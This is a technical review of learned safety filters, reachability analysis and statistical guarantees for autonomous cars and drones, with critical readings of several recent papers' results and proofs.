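Training with a safety cost changes the policy everywhere, including in situations it already handled well. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, try to avoid this when repairing an existing driving policy. They ask from which states that policy will stay safe without help, and from which other states a correction could bring the car back to them. The second question has the recursive answer

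$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the original policy stays safe from } x\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is already unsafe}\\ \beta\,\max_u G(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ a little below 1. $G$ is higher the sooner the car can return, and zero if it can't return safely. This is a narrower question than the one a safety value answers. A state can be safe for the best possible driver and still offer no way back to the states that the original policy can handle.

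The original policy's weights stay fixed. A second network adds a correction to the policy's planned path, but only while the car is outside the states that the policy can handle and $G$ indicates that it can return to them. The estimates of both conditions take the original model's internal features as input.

Guan and Li tested the edited policy on 1,708 simulated urban scenarios from the nuPlan dataset. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The edited policy was safe in 117 of those 244 and in 1,451 of the 1,464 that the original policy had handled safely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training data fixed 45.5% of the original failures, compared with 48.0% for the edited policy, but it kept only 871 of the safe scenarios safe. In total, unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140 with the edited policy and rose to about 726 with ordinary reinforcement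 learning. The edited policy's net reduction is 43%, lower than the 48% in the abstract, which leaves out the 13 new failures.

Guan and Li also prove that the edited policy never becomes unsafe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a state that is either safe under the original policy or recoverable. The proof assumes that both sets of states are known exactly and that the car's motion is deterministic apart from the disturbances. In the experiments, networks estimate the sets from simulations of limited length. The 140 remaining failures could come from errors in these estimates or from unrecoverable states, and the published totals don't separate the two.

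## A learned safety filter on a full-size car at the limit of grip

Jiang and colleagues installed a policy in a production car without a filter to check the policy's actions. Sahin and colleagues put a learned safety filter between the driver's controls and the wheels of a full-size electric car, then told a professional driver to try to leave the track.

This filter takes the road boundaries from a stored map instead of a camera, and locates the car on that map with satellite and inertial sensors. The safety value is derived from equations of motion rather than recorded driving. Sahin and colleagues cite SAGE as earlier work on safe sets that depend on what the vehicle perceives, though SAGE keeps the dynamics fixed. Sahin and colleagues make the safety value also depend on tyre grip, so one network can be used on a new course or a more slippery surface without retraining.

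### Eight variables and a tyre model

The vehicle model has eight state variables:

- the distance along the centreline, the sideways distance from it, and the angle between the car and the centreline;
- the speed, the yaw rate and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going;
- the current steering angle and the current driving or braking force.

An action sets how fast the steering angle and the force change, up to 0.6 radians and 12.8 kilonewtons (kN) per second. Turning the wheels from straight ahead to the limit of 0.53 radians therefore takes about 0.9 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s covers 18 m in that time. A safety value computed as if steering were instant would let the car get too close to the edge.

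Unlike the nominal model that made SafeSAC spin, this one includes tyres. The largest sideways force an axle can produce is

$$F_y^{\max} = \sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2 - 0.99\,F_x^2},$$

where $F_z$ is the load on the axle, $F_x$ the driving or braking force and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. With a load of 10 kN and $\mu = 0.92$, an axle that is not braking can provide 9.2 kN sideways. If it brakes with 6 kN, 7.0 kN is left for cornering, and at 9 kN only 2.1 kN.

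The margin function measures from the centre of gravity, so a car 1.8 m wide with a margin of 0.5 m has its outer wheels about 0.4 m over the line. Every result below on staying within the boundaries concerns the centre of gravity. The model also omits rollover and tyre wear.

### The road ahead as two lines

The network receives the left and right boundaries as lines in the car's own frame. Each line has 254 points, one per metre, and each point has two coordinates, which makes 1,016 numbers in total. An encoder compresses these to 64. The network also receives the car's relative position between the boundaries, its heading and motion, and its steering and force, but not the name of the track or the position along the lap. Two bends of the same shape therefore produce the same input wherever they are, which makes it possible to use the filter on an unfamiliar course.

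The lines cover five seconds of driving at the model's top speed of 50.8 m/s, or 254 m. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, stopping from that speed takes about 330 m, so the safety value has to depend on road that isn't in the network's input.

Friction and the size of the disturbance are also inputs. Training covers friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 but holds the coefficient constant within each imagined drive, so the safety value for a dry road doesn't account for an icy patch around the next bend.

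The disturbance setting runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the value used in most of the simulations, a car at 13 m/s may drift sideways at up to 2.1 m/s in whichever direction is worse. This severe assumption probably contributes to the high intervention rates reported below.

### Working backwards from the end

The solver comes from *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). Like a grid solver, it works backwards from the end of a time horizon, here 12 seconds. One network learns the value for the last half second and is then frozen. The next network learns the value for the half second before that, with the frozen network as its starting point. The full horizon takes 24 of these half-second windows. Because the recursion starts from a known end, it needs no discount factor and avoids the optimistic bias that discounting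 causes.

At each step, the solver picks the best action and the worst disturbance. It predicts the next state with the steering rate at its upper and lower limits and keeps the limit that leads to the higher value. It chooses the force the same way, and for each disturbance it keeps the limit that leads to the lower value. Checking only the limits is an approximation that works best when the time steps are short. A second network learns to reproduce these choices and later serves as the recovery policy, the counterpart of SAGE's safety policy.

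The training target thus includes the worst case that dropped out of the sampled target of Jiang and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues had already tried the solver on small racing cars, with an overhead picture of the track as input. On the real model car, a program drew this picture from a map, and a motion-capture system supplied the car's position, although they call the test vision-based. With the filter, the car completed ten laps at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. It collided three times in the first lap when the filter was off.

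### Scoring 129 candidate actions

At each control step the filter works as follows.

1. The driver or the driving program proposes an action.
2. The filter assembles 129 candidates. They are the proposal itself, the combinations of extreme steering and force rates, the recovery policy's action, and random actions.
3. It predicts the state that each candidate would lead to, and the network computes the safety values of all of them in one batch.
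4. Among the candidates that pass the acceptance condition, it executes the one closest to the proposal. It measures closeness relative to each control's range, so half the maximum steering rate counts as much as half the maximum force rate.
5. If no candidate passes, the recovery policy takes over.

If the proposal passes, its distance from itself is zero and it goes through unchanged.

With $x'_u$ for the predicted state under action $u$ and $\Delta t$ for the prediction time, the acceptance condition is

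$$V(x'_u) \;\ge\; \max\big\{(1-\rho\,\Delta t)\,V(x),\; 0\big\}, \qquad \rho = 3 \text{ per second}.$$

The rule limits how fast the car's safety value may fall. With a prediction time of 0.05 seconds, $1-\rho\,\Delta t$ is 0.85, so a value of 2 m may drop to 1.7 m in the next step, but a value of 0.2 m may drop only to 0.17 m. A driver who stays at this limit for a second brings the value from 2 m down to 0.08 m, which is still above zero.

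If the value is already negative, the maximum is 0, and an action passes only if it returns the car to the safe set within one step. A car far outside the set can rarely return that quickly, so the recovery policy usually has to act.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, explain why it is useful to limit how fast the safety value can fall. A controller that always takes the safest action never lets the value fall, which is far too cautious in the middle of the road. A controller that intervenes only near the boundary avoids this but can be abrupt. A rate limit leaves the driver free at first and tightens gradually.

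Functions that support a rule like this are called control barrier functions, and *Safety with Agency* proves that the safety value is one, mainly because the backward recursion ensures that the present value never exceeds the best next value. So from any safe state, at least one action keeps the value from falling and satisfies the rule. This holds for an exact value over a long enough horizon. The filter needs a fallback because a learned value can be wrong and 129 candidates can miss a narrow range of acceptable actions.

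The condition also leaves no margin for errors in the network, whereas SAGE used a 3 m threshold. Sahin and colleagues describe their learned value as uncertified and rely on tests.

### Unfamiliar tracks, known friction

The simulations used a racing controller deliberately tuned to demand too much of the tyres. Without the filter, the car left the track in every trial.

The safety value was trained on 27 racing circuits and tested on 11 courses laid out for a skidpad, a large paved area for handling tests. The test courses extend 3.4 m to either side of the centreline. The training circuits were either narrower than 2.2 m or wider than 3.5 m per side, so both the width and the shape of the test courses were new. With the correct friction coefficient of 0.92, the filter prevented all violations. It changed the controller's action in 74.2% of steps, and the car averaged 13.07 m/s. Safety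 values trained separately for each test course gave almost the same result, with changes in 74.1% of steps and an average speed of 13.16 m/s.

The next table gives results on the same 11 courses when friction also changed. The adaptive value received the correct friction coefficient each time. The fixed value was trained only at 0.92.

| Friction coefficient | Violations, fixed value | Violations, adaptive value | Mean speed, adaptive value | Mean speed, value trained for this friction |
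| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 5.32 m/s | 5.66 m/s |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 8.93 m/s | 9.32 m/s |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 13.07 m/s | 13.39 m/s |
| 1.2 | 43.3% | 0% | 14.96 m/s | 15.14 m/s |
| 1.6 | 53.3% | 0% | 16.84 m/s | 17.29 m/s |
| 2.0 | 53.3% | 0% | 18.91 m/s | 19.13 m/s |

A single network covering the whole range loses at most 0.45 m/s compared with a specialist, a small loss given that it avoids retraining. However, each entry rests on 30 trials, and even if none of them fail, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. The simulator also used the same equations as the training, so these results can't reveal errors in the vehicle model.

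### When the friction estimate is wrong

Sahin and colleagues also varied the true friction and the assumed friction independently between 0.52 and 1.32. Errors of about 0.10 in the assumed friction caused no violations. When the true friction was 0.92, violations occurred in 40% of trials if the assumed friction was 0.20 too low and in 43% if it was 0.20 too high. An error of 0.30 in either direction raised the rate to about 90%.

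Overestimation is the easier case to understand. Suppose the car enters a bend with a radius of 12 m at the highest speed that the assumed friction allows. The tightest path it can really follow has a radius of

$$12\text{ m} \times \frac{\mu_{\text{assumed}}}{\mu_{\text{true}}}.$$

For a true friction coefficient of 0.92, overestimates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 give turning radii of 13.3, 14.6 and 15.9 m. The car then runs 1.3, 2.6 or 3.9 m wide on a course with 3.4 m to either side. The calculation ignores corrections along the way, but it is consistent with small errors being harmless and large ones disastrous. It also suggests why overestimation is worse on slippery ground, where the same error is a larger fraction of the grip. At a true value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused violations in 73% of trials, while assuming 0.52 caused them in 17%.

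Underestimating grip also causes failures, which is more surprising. A car with more grip can generally follow any path that a car with less grip can, so the pessimistic safe set is cautious. But the filter chooses its actions by predicting their effects, and those predictions assume less grip than the tyres have. A steering command that would bring a sliding car gently back to the middle can send a car with good grip across the track. A pessimistic filter also overrides the driver more often, so the car spends more time under commands meant for a more slippery surface. Interventions rose from 60% of steps at the most optimistic assumption to 92% at the most pessimistic. In the table above, too, the fixed value intervened in 90% of steps at a friction coefficient of 2.0 but still failed in over half the trials.

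An engineer therefore can't just enter a low friction coefficient and accept a slower car. Sahin and colleagues tried a more careful form of pessimism, using the lowest safety value across a band of 10% around the assumed friction. The car had no violations and was slower on the unfamiliar courses, at 12.66 m/s instead of 13.07. But they report results only for a band centred on the correct friction, so whether the method tolerates larger errors is unknown.

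Estimating the friction coefficient to within 0.10 is hard while driving. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) compared several estimators on a simulated drive. Those that work during the drive had average errors of 0.10 to 0.29, while a method that processes the whole recording afterwards reached 0.05. Even the best live estimator's error would therefore often exceed the filter's tolerance.

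Maximum tyre grip is hard to estimate because it becomes apparent only near the limit. Ojala therefore made the simulated drive aggressive and expects worse results in normal traffic. A racing car is near the limit much of the time, which helps, but its controller still needs an estimate of a bend's friction before the car enters it.

### A driver trying to leave the track

The car tests took place on a dry skidpad whose friction coefficient the team had already identified as 0.92. On an oval course, the professional driver tried to steer the car out of the corridor, but it stayed inside in every session. Its top speed was 20.8 m/s, and the 99th percentile of its acceleration was 0.99 g, about the most that ordinary tyres can produce. In the sessions with a clean sideslip estimate, sideslip almost never exceeded 6.6 degrees, so the car was cornering hard without sliding much.

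The filter changed the driver's command in 84.1% of the samples taken while the car was moving. This figure counts tiny corrections and complete reversals alike, but near the boundary many of the changes were reversals. When the safety value was low and the filter intervened, the applied steering was in the driver's direction only 12% to 37% of the time. Interventions rose from 15% of samples in the tenth with the highest safety values to 99% near a value of zero, which is the gradual tightening the acceptance condition is meant to produce.

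A rate of 84% is unsurprising when the driver is trying to crash through the boundary. None of these experiments tested how often the filter would disturb a competent driver who is trying to stay on the road.

The measured acceleration also showed an error in the vehicle model. A friction coefficient of 0.92 allows at most about 0.92 g, yet the car reached 0.99 g. In sessions with the autonomous controller, the model overestimated the available acceleration over much of the range and underestimated it near the limit, by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction. Despite this mismatch, which the simulations could not have tested, the car stayed inside the boundaries.

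The team also gave the filter wrong friction coefficients of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00, again without a violation. These errors are close to or within the tolerance found in simulation. The car tests therefore support the simulated finding that the filter tolerates small friction errors, but they don't confirm that larger ones make it fail, because the team didn't test the first values that failed in simulation, 0.72 and 1.12, on the car.

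Dallas and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, ran a similar test with a safety value trained for one oval. Their filter slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns, before it reached the edge. They also simulated one turn using only the driver's commands, and the simulated car left the track. Simulation is useful here because no one can repeat a human drive exactly with the filter off.

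### Lap times

To measure how much the filter reduces performance on an unfamiliar course, Sahin and colleagues had the autonomous controller drive ten laps with each of three versions of the safety value. They trained the first on the skidpad courses, including the test oval, and the second only on the 27 racing circuits. They made the third by training the second further on data from the test oval.

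The three versions averaged 18.43, 18.08 and 17.85 seconds per lap on the oval, a spread of 3.1%. The version that had never seen the oval was faster than the one trained on it. On a second, bean-shaped course, the first two versions were within 0.08 seconds of each other. Training on the course in advance evidently makes little difference to lap time.

The lap times don't show how much the filter slows a car, because there was no unfiltered run with a competent controller. The tests also covered only two gentle shapes on one flat, dry surface, a narrow sample compared with the simulated courses. Judging by the average speeds and times, a lap of the oval is about 235 m long. The network receives 254 m of boundary, so on this course the filter always had the whole lap in its input.

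### What a camera would have to supply

To replace the map, a camera system would have to produce the same two boundary lines. Current systems output such lines, but much shorter ones. The model in *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes each road boundary with 20 points in an area that extends 30 m ahead of the car, using a stored map built from earlier drives.

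Accuracy also falls with distance. *SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) lists results for MapTR, an established camera-only method. MapTR's precision score for road boundaries is 60.1 out of 100 when the mapped area extends 30 m ahead and 35.7 when it extends 60 m. At the score's loosest setting, a boundary counts as correct if it is off by up to 1.5 m on average, almost half the distance from the skidpad's centreline to its edge. If a boundary appears 1 m too far out, the margin is 1 m too high.

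Predicting the road beyond sensor range doesn't work well enough yet. Gomez, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Vectorized Maps Beyond Vehicle View*, trained a network to extend a map about 120 m past the roughly 70 m that onboard sensors usually cover. In the extended part, its lane centrelines were wrong by 7 to 8 m on average, even though the test roads had no junctions or roundabouts and the network started from a perfect map of the visible part.

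A slower car needs a shorter stretch of accurate boundary. At 20.8 m/s, the highest speed in the car tests, a car on dry pavement takes about 24 m to stop once the brakes are fully on, so 60 m of accurate boundary might be enough for a filter retrained for such speeds. Sharp bends would still be a problem because they hide the road beyond them. Feng and colleagues rejected LiDAR scans as the input for their small racing cars for this reason, and a camera at windscreen height has the same limitation.

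Another option is to keep the map and use the camera only to locate the car on it. According to *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026), most autonomous race cars rely on precise satellite positioning, and accurate visual positioning above 200 km/h doesn't exist yet. The skidpad tests stayed below 75 km/h, where visual positioning is easier.

The camera would also have to help estimate friction, which the map didn't provide either. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) proposes to recognise the type of surface ahead, convert it into an expected friction coefficient and correct that estimate from the car's motion. Estimators based on motion alone react only after the car has begun to behave differently. This filter would need the visual estimate to be accurate to within about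 0.10 before the car reaches the bend, and two roads that look alike can differ in friction by more than that.

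## How fast a safety check runs and what it proves

In work on safety filters, "verification" can mean evaluating a safety value for the present state, which happens many times a second while the car drives. It can also mean proving, usually before the drive, that the safety value or the whole controller is right. Chen and colleagues use the first meaning when they write that reachability allows "low-latency safety verification". They concede that a neural approximation loses the hard guarantees of the exact theory, so SAGE can quickly compute a safety value that is wrong.

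### One evaluation instead of many simulations

Without a safety value, a computer has to simulate what could happen after an action. Suppose a car can choose among three steering and three pedal commands ten times a second. Over two seconds, that gives $9^{20}$ possible sequences, or about 12 quintillion. The action is safe if at least one sequence avoids failure, but a planner can try only a tiny fraction of them and may miss those that do.

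A safety critic does the search over possible continuations during training. Each update passes the outcome of the best continuation back one step, so after enough updates the value of an action reflects what the car can do several seconds later. Evaluating the critic takes the same amount of time whether the danger is one step away or fifty.

Evaluating SAGE's safety critic takes little computation. Going by the published layer sizes, the critic needs about 11,000 multiplications for one state and action. The image encoder that runs before it needs at least 35 million, over 3,000 times as many. At a billion multiplications a second, the critic would take about 11 microseconds and the encoder at least 35 milliseconds. Graphics processors are far faster, but the encoder still accounts for nearly all of the multiplications. Chen and colleagues list the computers they used but give no measured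 time for the safety check or the whole control step.

### What a delay costs

Perception was also the slowest part of the system on two real race cars built by students. *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing* (2020) reports that visual perception accounts for nearly 60% of the total delay on the electric car DUT18 Driverless, so even an instantaneous safety check, planner and controller would cut the delay by only about 40%. *The Autonomous Racing Software Stack of the KIT19d* (2020) reports a median of 13.5 ms for perception and cycle times below 50 ms for every part of the software.

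A car moving at speed $v$ travels a distance $v\tau$ during the delay $\tau$ between an image and the car's response. If the delay is 50 ms, the car travels 0.7 m at 53 km/h, SAGE's average speed, and 3.3 m at 237 km/h, the record average speed at Thruxton. The latter distance is more than SAGE's threshold of 3.0 m.

For the braking car from the first section, this comparison is exact, because coasting lowers its safety value by one metre for every metre travelled. If the filter reacts to an image with a value of 3.0 m, the car travels 3.3 m before the brakes come on, and the value falls to −0.3 m. With a threshold of 3.0 m, the delay can be at most 204 ms at 53 km/h and 46 ms at 237 km/h. A car running almost parallel to the track edge loses less value. At an angle of 10 degrees, 3.3 m of travel brings it 0.6 m closer to the edge.

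Chen and colleagues chose 3.0 m as a rough allowance for the length of the car and set none of it aside for delay. SAGE may still have learned to allow for some delay, because its simulator carries out each command on arrival and keeps running without waiting for the next one. The car therefore keeps moving while the program computes, and the recorded transitions include the training computer's delay. On a slower computer, the same critic would be too optimistic.

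A faster encoder is not automatically the better choice. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argues that developers can trade accuracy against delay, and proposes a single score that covers both. For a safety filter, the reserve that the threshold has to cover is roughly

$$\epsilon \approx e + v\tau,$$

where $e$ is the error in the safety value. Compare an encoder that causes an error of 0.5 m and takes 20 ms with one that causes 0.2 m and takes 60 ms. At 53 km/h the quick encoder needs a reserve of 0.8 m and the accurate one 1.1 m. At 18 km/h the order reverses, with 0.6 m for the quick one and 0.5 m for the accurate one.

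### Solving the equation on board

Weekly and Bayen's graphics-processor solver, described in the first section, recomputes the grid solution while the robot runs, so it needs no learned value. It takes two to four measured state variables as input, not an image. They timed it on the NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card, and on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots.

| State variables | Grid points per variable | RTX 4000 Ada | Jetson AGX Thor | Travel at 53 km/h during the Jetson's computation |
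| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 101 | 102 ms | 355 ms | 5.2 m |
| 4 | 31 | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms | 0.8 m |

A car could look up its state in the last finished solution while the processor computes the next one. The computing time would then limit only how quickly the safety value reflects a change in conditions. Finding the car's position and speed takes additional time.

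To check accuracy, Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one. In the three-variable problem, with 51 points per variable, the two unsafe sets differed in size by four cells out of about 11,200. In the four-variable problem, the new solver's unsafe set was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller, which is less cautious. Most of the gap arose because the solvers treated the grid's outer edge differently and used different numerical smoothing. When both settings were aligned, the cell counts agreed to within 0.6%. The quick version uses 32-bit arithmetic, which changed the classification of at most 0.1% of the cells.

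None of these comparisons measures the error from the coarse grid, because both solvers used the same grid. If 31 points cover 60 m of road, they are 2 m apart, and the position of a boundary between two points is uncertain by about that much. Weekly and Bayen also haven't yet tested the solver as a safety filter. Their one closed-loop demonstration assigns six simulated quadcopters to wildfires. They say the most important test is to compare the solver with precomputed and neural safety values under changing disturbances.

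### Searching for images that make a controller fail

A grid solver can help examine a controller that takes images as input, even though the solver can't take them itself. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) studies a light aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m away from the centreline.

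The aircraft's state has only three variables: two for position and one for heading. That made the following search possible.

1. Lay a grid of 101 points per variable over the state space, about a million states in all.
2. Render the camera image at each state, run the network on it and store the steering command.
3. Solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with the stored commands in place of the best possible action.
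4. Collect the images from all states with a negative value.

As in RCRL, the resulting value is the smallest margin under the controller, not under the safest possible driving. Chakraborty and Bansal also solved the equation for a perfect camera network. If a state was safe with the perfect network but unsafe with the real one, a vision error had to be the cause.

In one group of failures, the network mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the stripe in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on the runway at night, when the stripe was too dark to notice. From other starting points, the aircraft did worse at night because the centreline was hard to see. Testing the network alone would have revealed estimation errors in all these places, but not which of them made the aircraft leave the runway.

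The reachability search took 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reachability, because most of the time goes into rendering images, and a simulation that reused the stored steering commands would probably have been much quicker too. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the stripe failure once, which takes under 15 minutes at six seconds per run. But the reachability search maps all the failures on the grid, while random runs build up that map only slowly.

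In a second case, an indoor robot with five state variables, the safety check took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and querying the network. The robot steered toward gaps too narrow for it, a glass door and one wall. Recolouring that wall in the image corrected the network's prediction.

Each map is valid for only one place and time of day, and the method depends on a simulator that renders what the real camera would record. The method also proves nothing about states between the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal suggested retraining the network on the failures, and two later groups built related ideas into training. One group bounds a camera controller's behaviour over a range of images, and the other proves properties of the safety value.

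### A bound for a camera controller

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, tried to prove that a lane-following controller keeps its car in the lane. This is hard because nobody has an equation for the image a camera will record in a given state, since light, shadows and road texture change it.

An image generator $g(s,z)$ replaces the missing equation. Its inputs are the car's state $s$ and a vector $z$ of ten numbers between −1 and 1, which stands for everything else that affects the picture. For the CARLA driving simulator, the generator was trained on 20,000 images with known states from several towns and weather conditions. It outputs a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the same size as the images the controller uses to drive. Each image contains 128 numbers, compared with 82,944 in SAGE's camera image.

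The reachability step runs forwards from one starting state, not backwards from failure as in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. If $S_t$ is the set of states the car could be in after $t$ steps, the next set is

$$S_{t+1} = \big\{ f(s,\pi(o)) \;:\; s \in S_t,\; \|o - g(s,z)\| \le \eta \text{ for some } z \big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the equation of motion, $\pi$ is the controller, $o$ is an image and $\eta$ is an allowance for the generator's error. The program α,β-CROWN calculates guaranteed limits on the controller's steering for all these images at once, and $f$ converts those limits into a range of positions. If the whole range stays within 1 m of the lane's centre for $K$ steps, the starting state counts as verified.

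This check covers every image the generator can produce, including sequences in which the light changes at each step. But the ranges grow, because a small range of steering commands leads to a range of positions, which leads to more possible images and a wider range of commands. A safe controller can therefore fail the check over a long horizon.

Starting states are treated differently, which is why the method is only "semi-probabilistic". Ma and colleagues check a random sample of $N$ states instead of all of them. If $m$ pass, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new starting state is safe for $K$ steps is at least

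$$\frac{m}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that a sample's share differs from the true share by more than $a$ with probability at most $2e^{-2Na^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $a$ gives the correction. The paper uses 2,000 states and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the correction 3.0 percentage points. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the lower bound on the true share is only 97.0%.

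The controller is trained to pass the check. It already drives well when this training begins. The training penalises wide ranges of predicted positions, concentrates on the starting states that are hardest to verify, and lengthens the horizon in stages.

In CARLA, the trained controller had higher bounds than three other methods over the horizons tested, and it drove about as well. One of those methods was RESPO, by Ganai and colleagues, which the Safety Gym section covers. RESPO doesn't train for easy verification, so its bounds may be lower partly because its network is hard to analyse, rather than because its car leaves the lane more often.

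The team then used a miniature city and an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale model race car with a front camera. They adapted the CARLA generator using 400 images they had labelled by hand. The trained controller again had the highest bounds.

The proof assumes that for every state and every visual condition, some $z$ yields an image within $\eta$ of the real one. In an expanded version of the paper, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for the best $z$ for each image in a test set. The average error fell quickly as they gave the generator more input numbers. But the assumption concerns the largest error, and the average can be low even if the generator can't reproduce a few images at all. For example, the proof doesn't cover snow if the generator hasn't learned to produce images of lanes under snow. Ma, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their images are small and grey, and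 that higher resolution needs further research.

### What a series of safe samples proves

Statistical guarantees can also do without any analysis of the network. Suppose a tester draws starting states at random, lets the car drive from each and sees no failure in $n$ independent runs. If the true failure probability were $p$, the chance of such a series would be $(1-p)^n$. For any $p$ of 1% or more, that is at most $0.99^n$. To push it below one in a million, $n$ has to satisfy

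$$0.99^n \le 10^{-6} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 10^{6}}{-\ln 0.99} = \frac{13.816}{0.01005} \approx 1374.6.$$

After 1,375 runs without a failure, the system's failure probability is below 1% with confidence $1-10^{-6}$. The confidence refers to the test, meaning that a system with a failure probability of 1% or more would pass at most one such test in a million.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for confidence $1-10^{-6}$ |
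| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. Even a 1% failure rate per run would be far too high for a car in traffic.

The formula applies only if the runs are independent and the system is finished before testing. Successive camera images from one drive are not independent runs, and at 20 images a second, 1,375 of them cover only 69 seconds of driving. If an engineer adjusts the threshold until all 1,375 runs succeed, those runs have become training data, and the system must be tested on new ones.

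The most restrictive condition is that the runs come from the same distribution as later use. Suppose some condition is $k$ times as common in use as in the test, and no other condition has a higher ratio. Then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le k\, p_{\text{test}}.$$

If 5% of the test runs were on wet roads and half of the later driving is, $k$ is 10 and the guarantee weakens from 1% to 10%. If no test run was on a wet road, $k$ has no limit. The car could pass every test and still fail on every wet road, so the 1% guarantee doesn't apply to rainy days or, for the same reason, to new roads. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs, like those for learned world models, can warn that conditions have changed, but they don't give a new failure probability.

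### Certifying a region in two stages

A single guarantee for all states can be very cautious, because a few bad regions weaken it everywhere. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a coarse certificate computed in advance with a finer one computed in flight. Its example is a simulated race between two drones. The safety value is computed from 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of both drones, and also requires one drone to overtake the other before a gate.

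For the coarse certificate, the program simulates pairs of neighbouring starting states under the same commands and records how far apart each pair drifts. It then lowers the margins along the predicted path by enough to cover the largest drift. If the drone still succeeds with the lowered margins, the program certifies the state.

If the drone is outside the certified region, the program places a ball around the nearest point of the region's boundary and simulates runs from random states in the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the closest failure and tries again with new samples. It uses the learned policy inside the certified region or the ball. Elsewhere, a slower planner tries to bring the drone back to a certified state.

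Smith and colleagues calculate the number of samples from

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted failure probability here, not the filter's threshold, $\beta$ the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and $d$ the number of quantities fitted to the samples. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $d = 1$, they use 158 samples. The 10% risk is high because a lower one would have needed more samples than the drone has time for.

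The proof of the coarse certificate seems to have a gap. It bounds the drift at each time step separately, but the certificate needs all the bounds to hold at once. For the 30 steps that Smith and colleagues simulate, the same formula with $d = 30$ requires about 740 samples. The local certificate has a related weakness, which they acknowledge. It treats the last batch of samples as a fresh test, but the loop can try up to ten times, so it has up to ten chances to pass by luck.

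The paper also states that the probabilities hold for the sampled states, not for the states the drone meets in a race. The evidence for race states comes from simulation, where the combined system succeeded more often over 500 starts than any alternative tested.

A complete decision also takes too long, averaging 126 ms on a workstation with an RTX 4080 graphics card when the drone needs a new command every 100 ms. The simulation can pause until the computer finishes, but a real drone would keep flying. Simulating futures during the race takes most of that time, and a stored safety value avoids this step. Smith and colleagues note that with enough memory to store the coarse certificate for all 12 variables, checking it would take a single lookup.

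### Proving the safety value itself

Sampling leaves open whether a failure lies between the samples. For a small network and a known equation of motion, a solver can rule that out. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, prove two properties of a learned value. With signs reversed so that positive means safe, they are

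$$V(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; l(x) \ge 0, \qquad\qquad V(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(x') \ge 0,$$

where $x'$ is the next state under a fixed backup controller. The left condition means that no state in the learned safe set has already broken a constraint. The right one means that the backup controller never leaves the set. Together they imply that a vehicle starting in the set can stay safe forever.

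The proof doesn't require the learned value to equal the true safety value. A network that is negative everywhere satisfies both conditions, but its certified set is empty, so the size of that set matters as much as the proof.

Clement and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear as long as no unit switches between these two cases. A solver can use a yes-or-no variable for each unit's case and search all the combinations for a state that violates a condition. If it finds none, this proves that the condition holds for every state in the chosen range. Otherwise, training continues with the violating state as an example.

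Such searches can take very long, so it helps to remove most violations first. An earlier method looked for them by following the network's gradient from random points, which finds isolated states and can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues use random decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, then train on samples from the boxes that seem to contain violations. The solver runs only when this search finds no violations.

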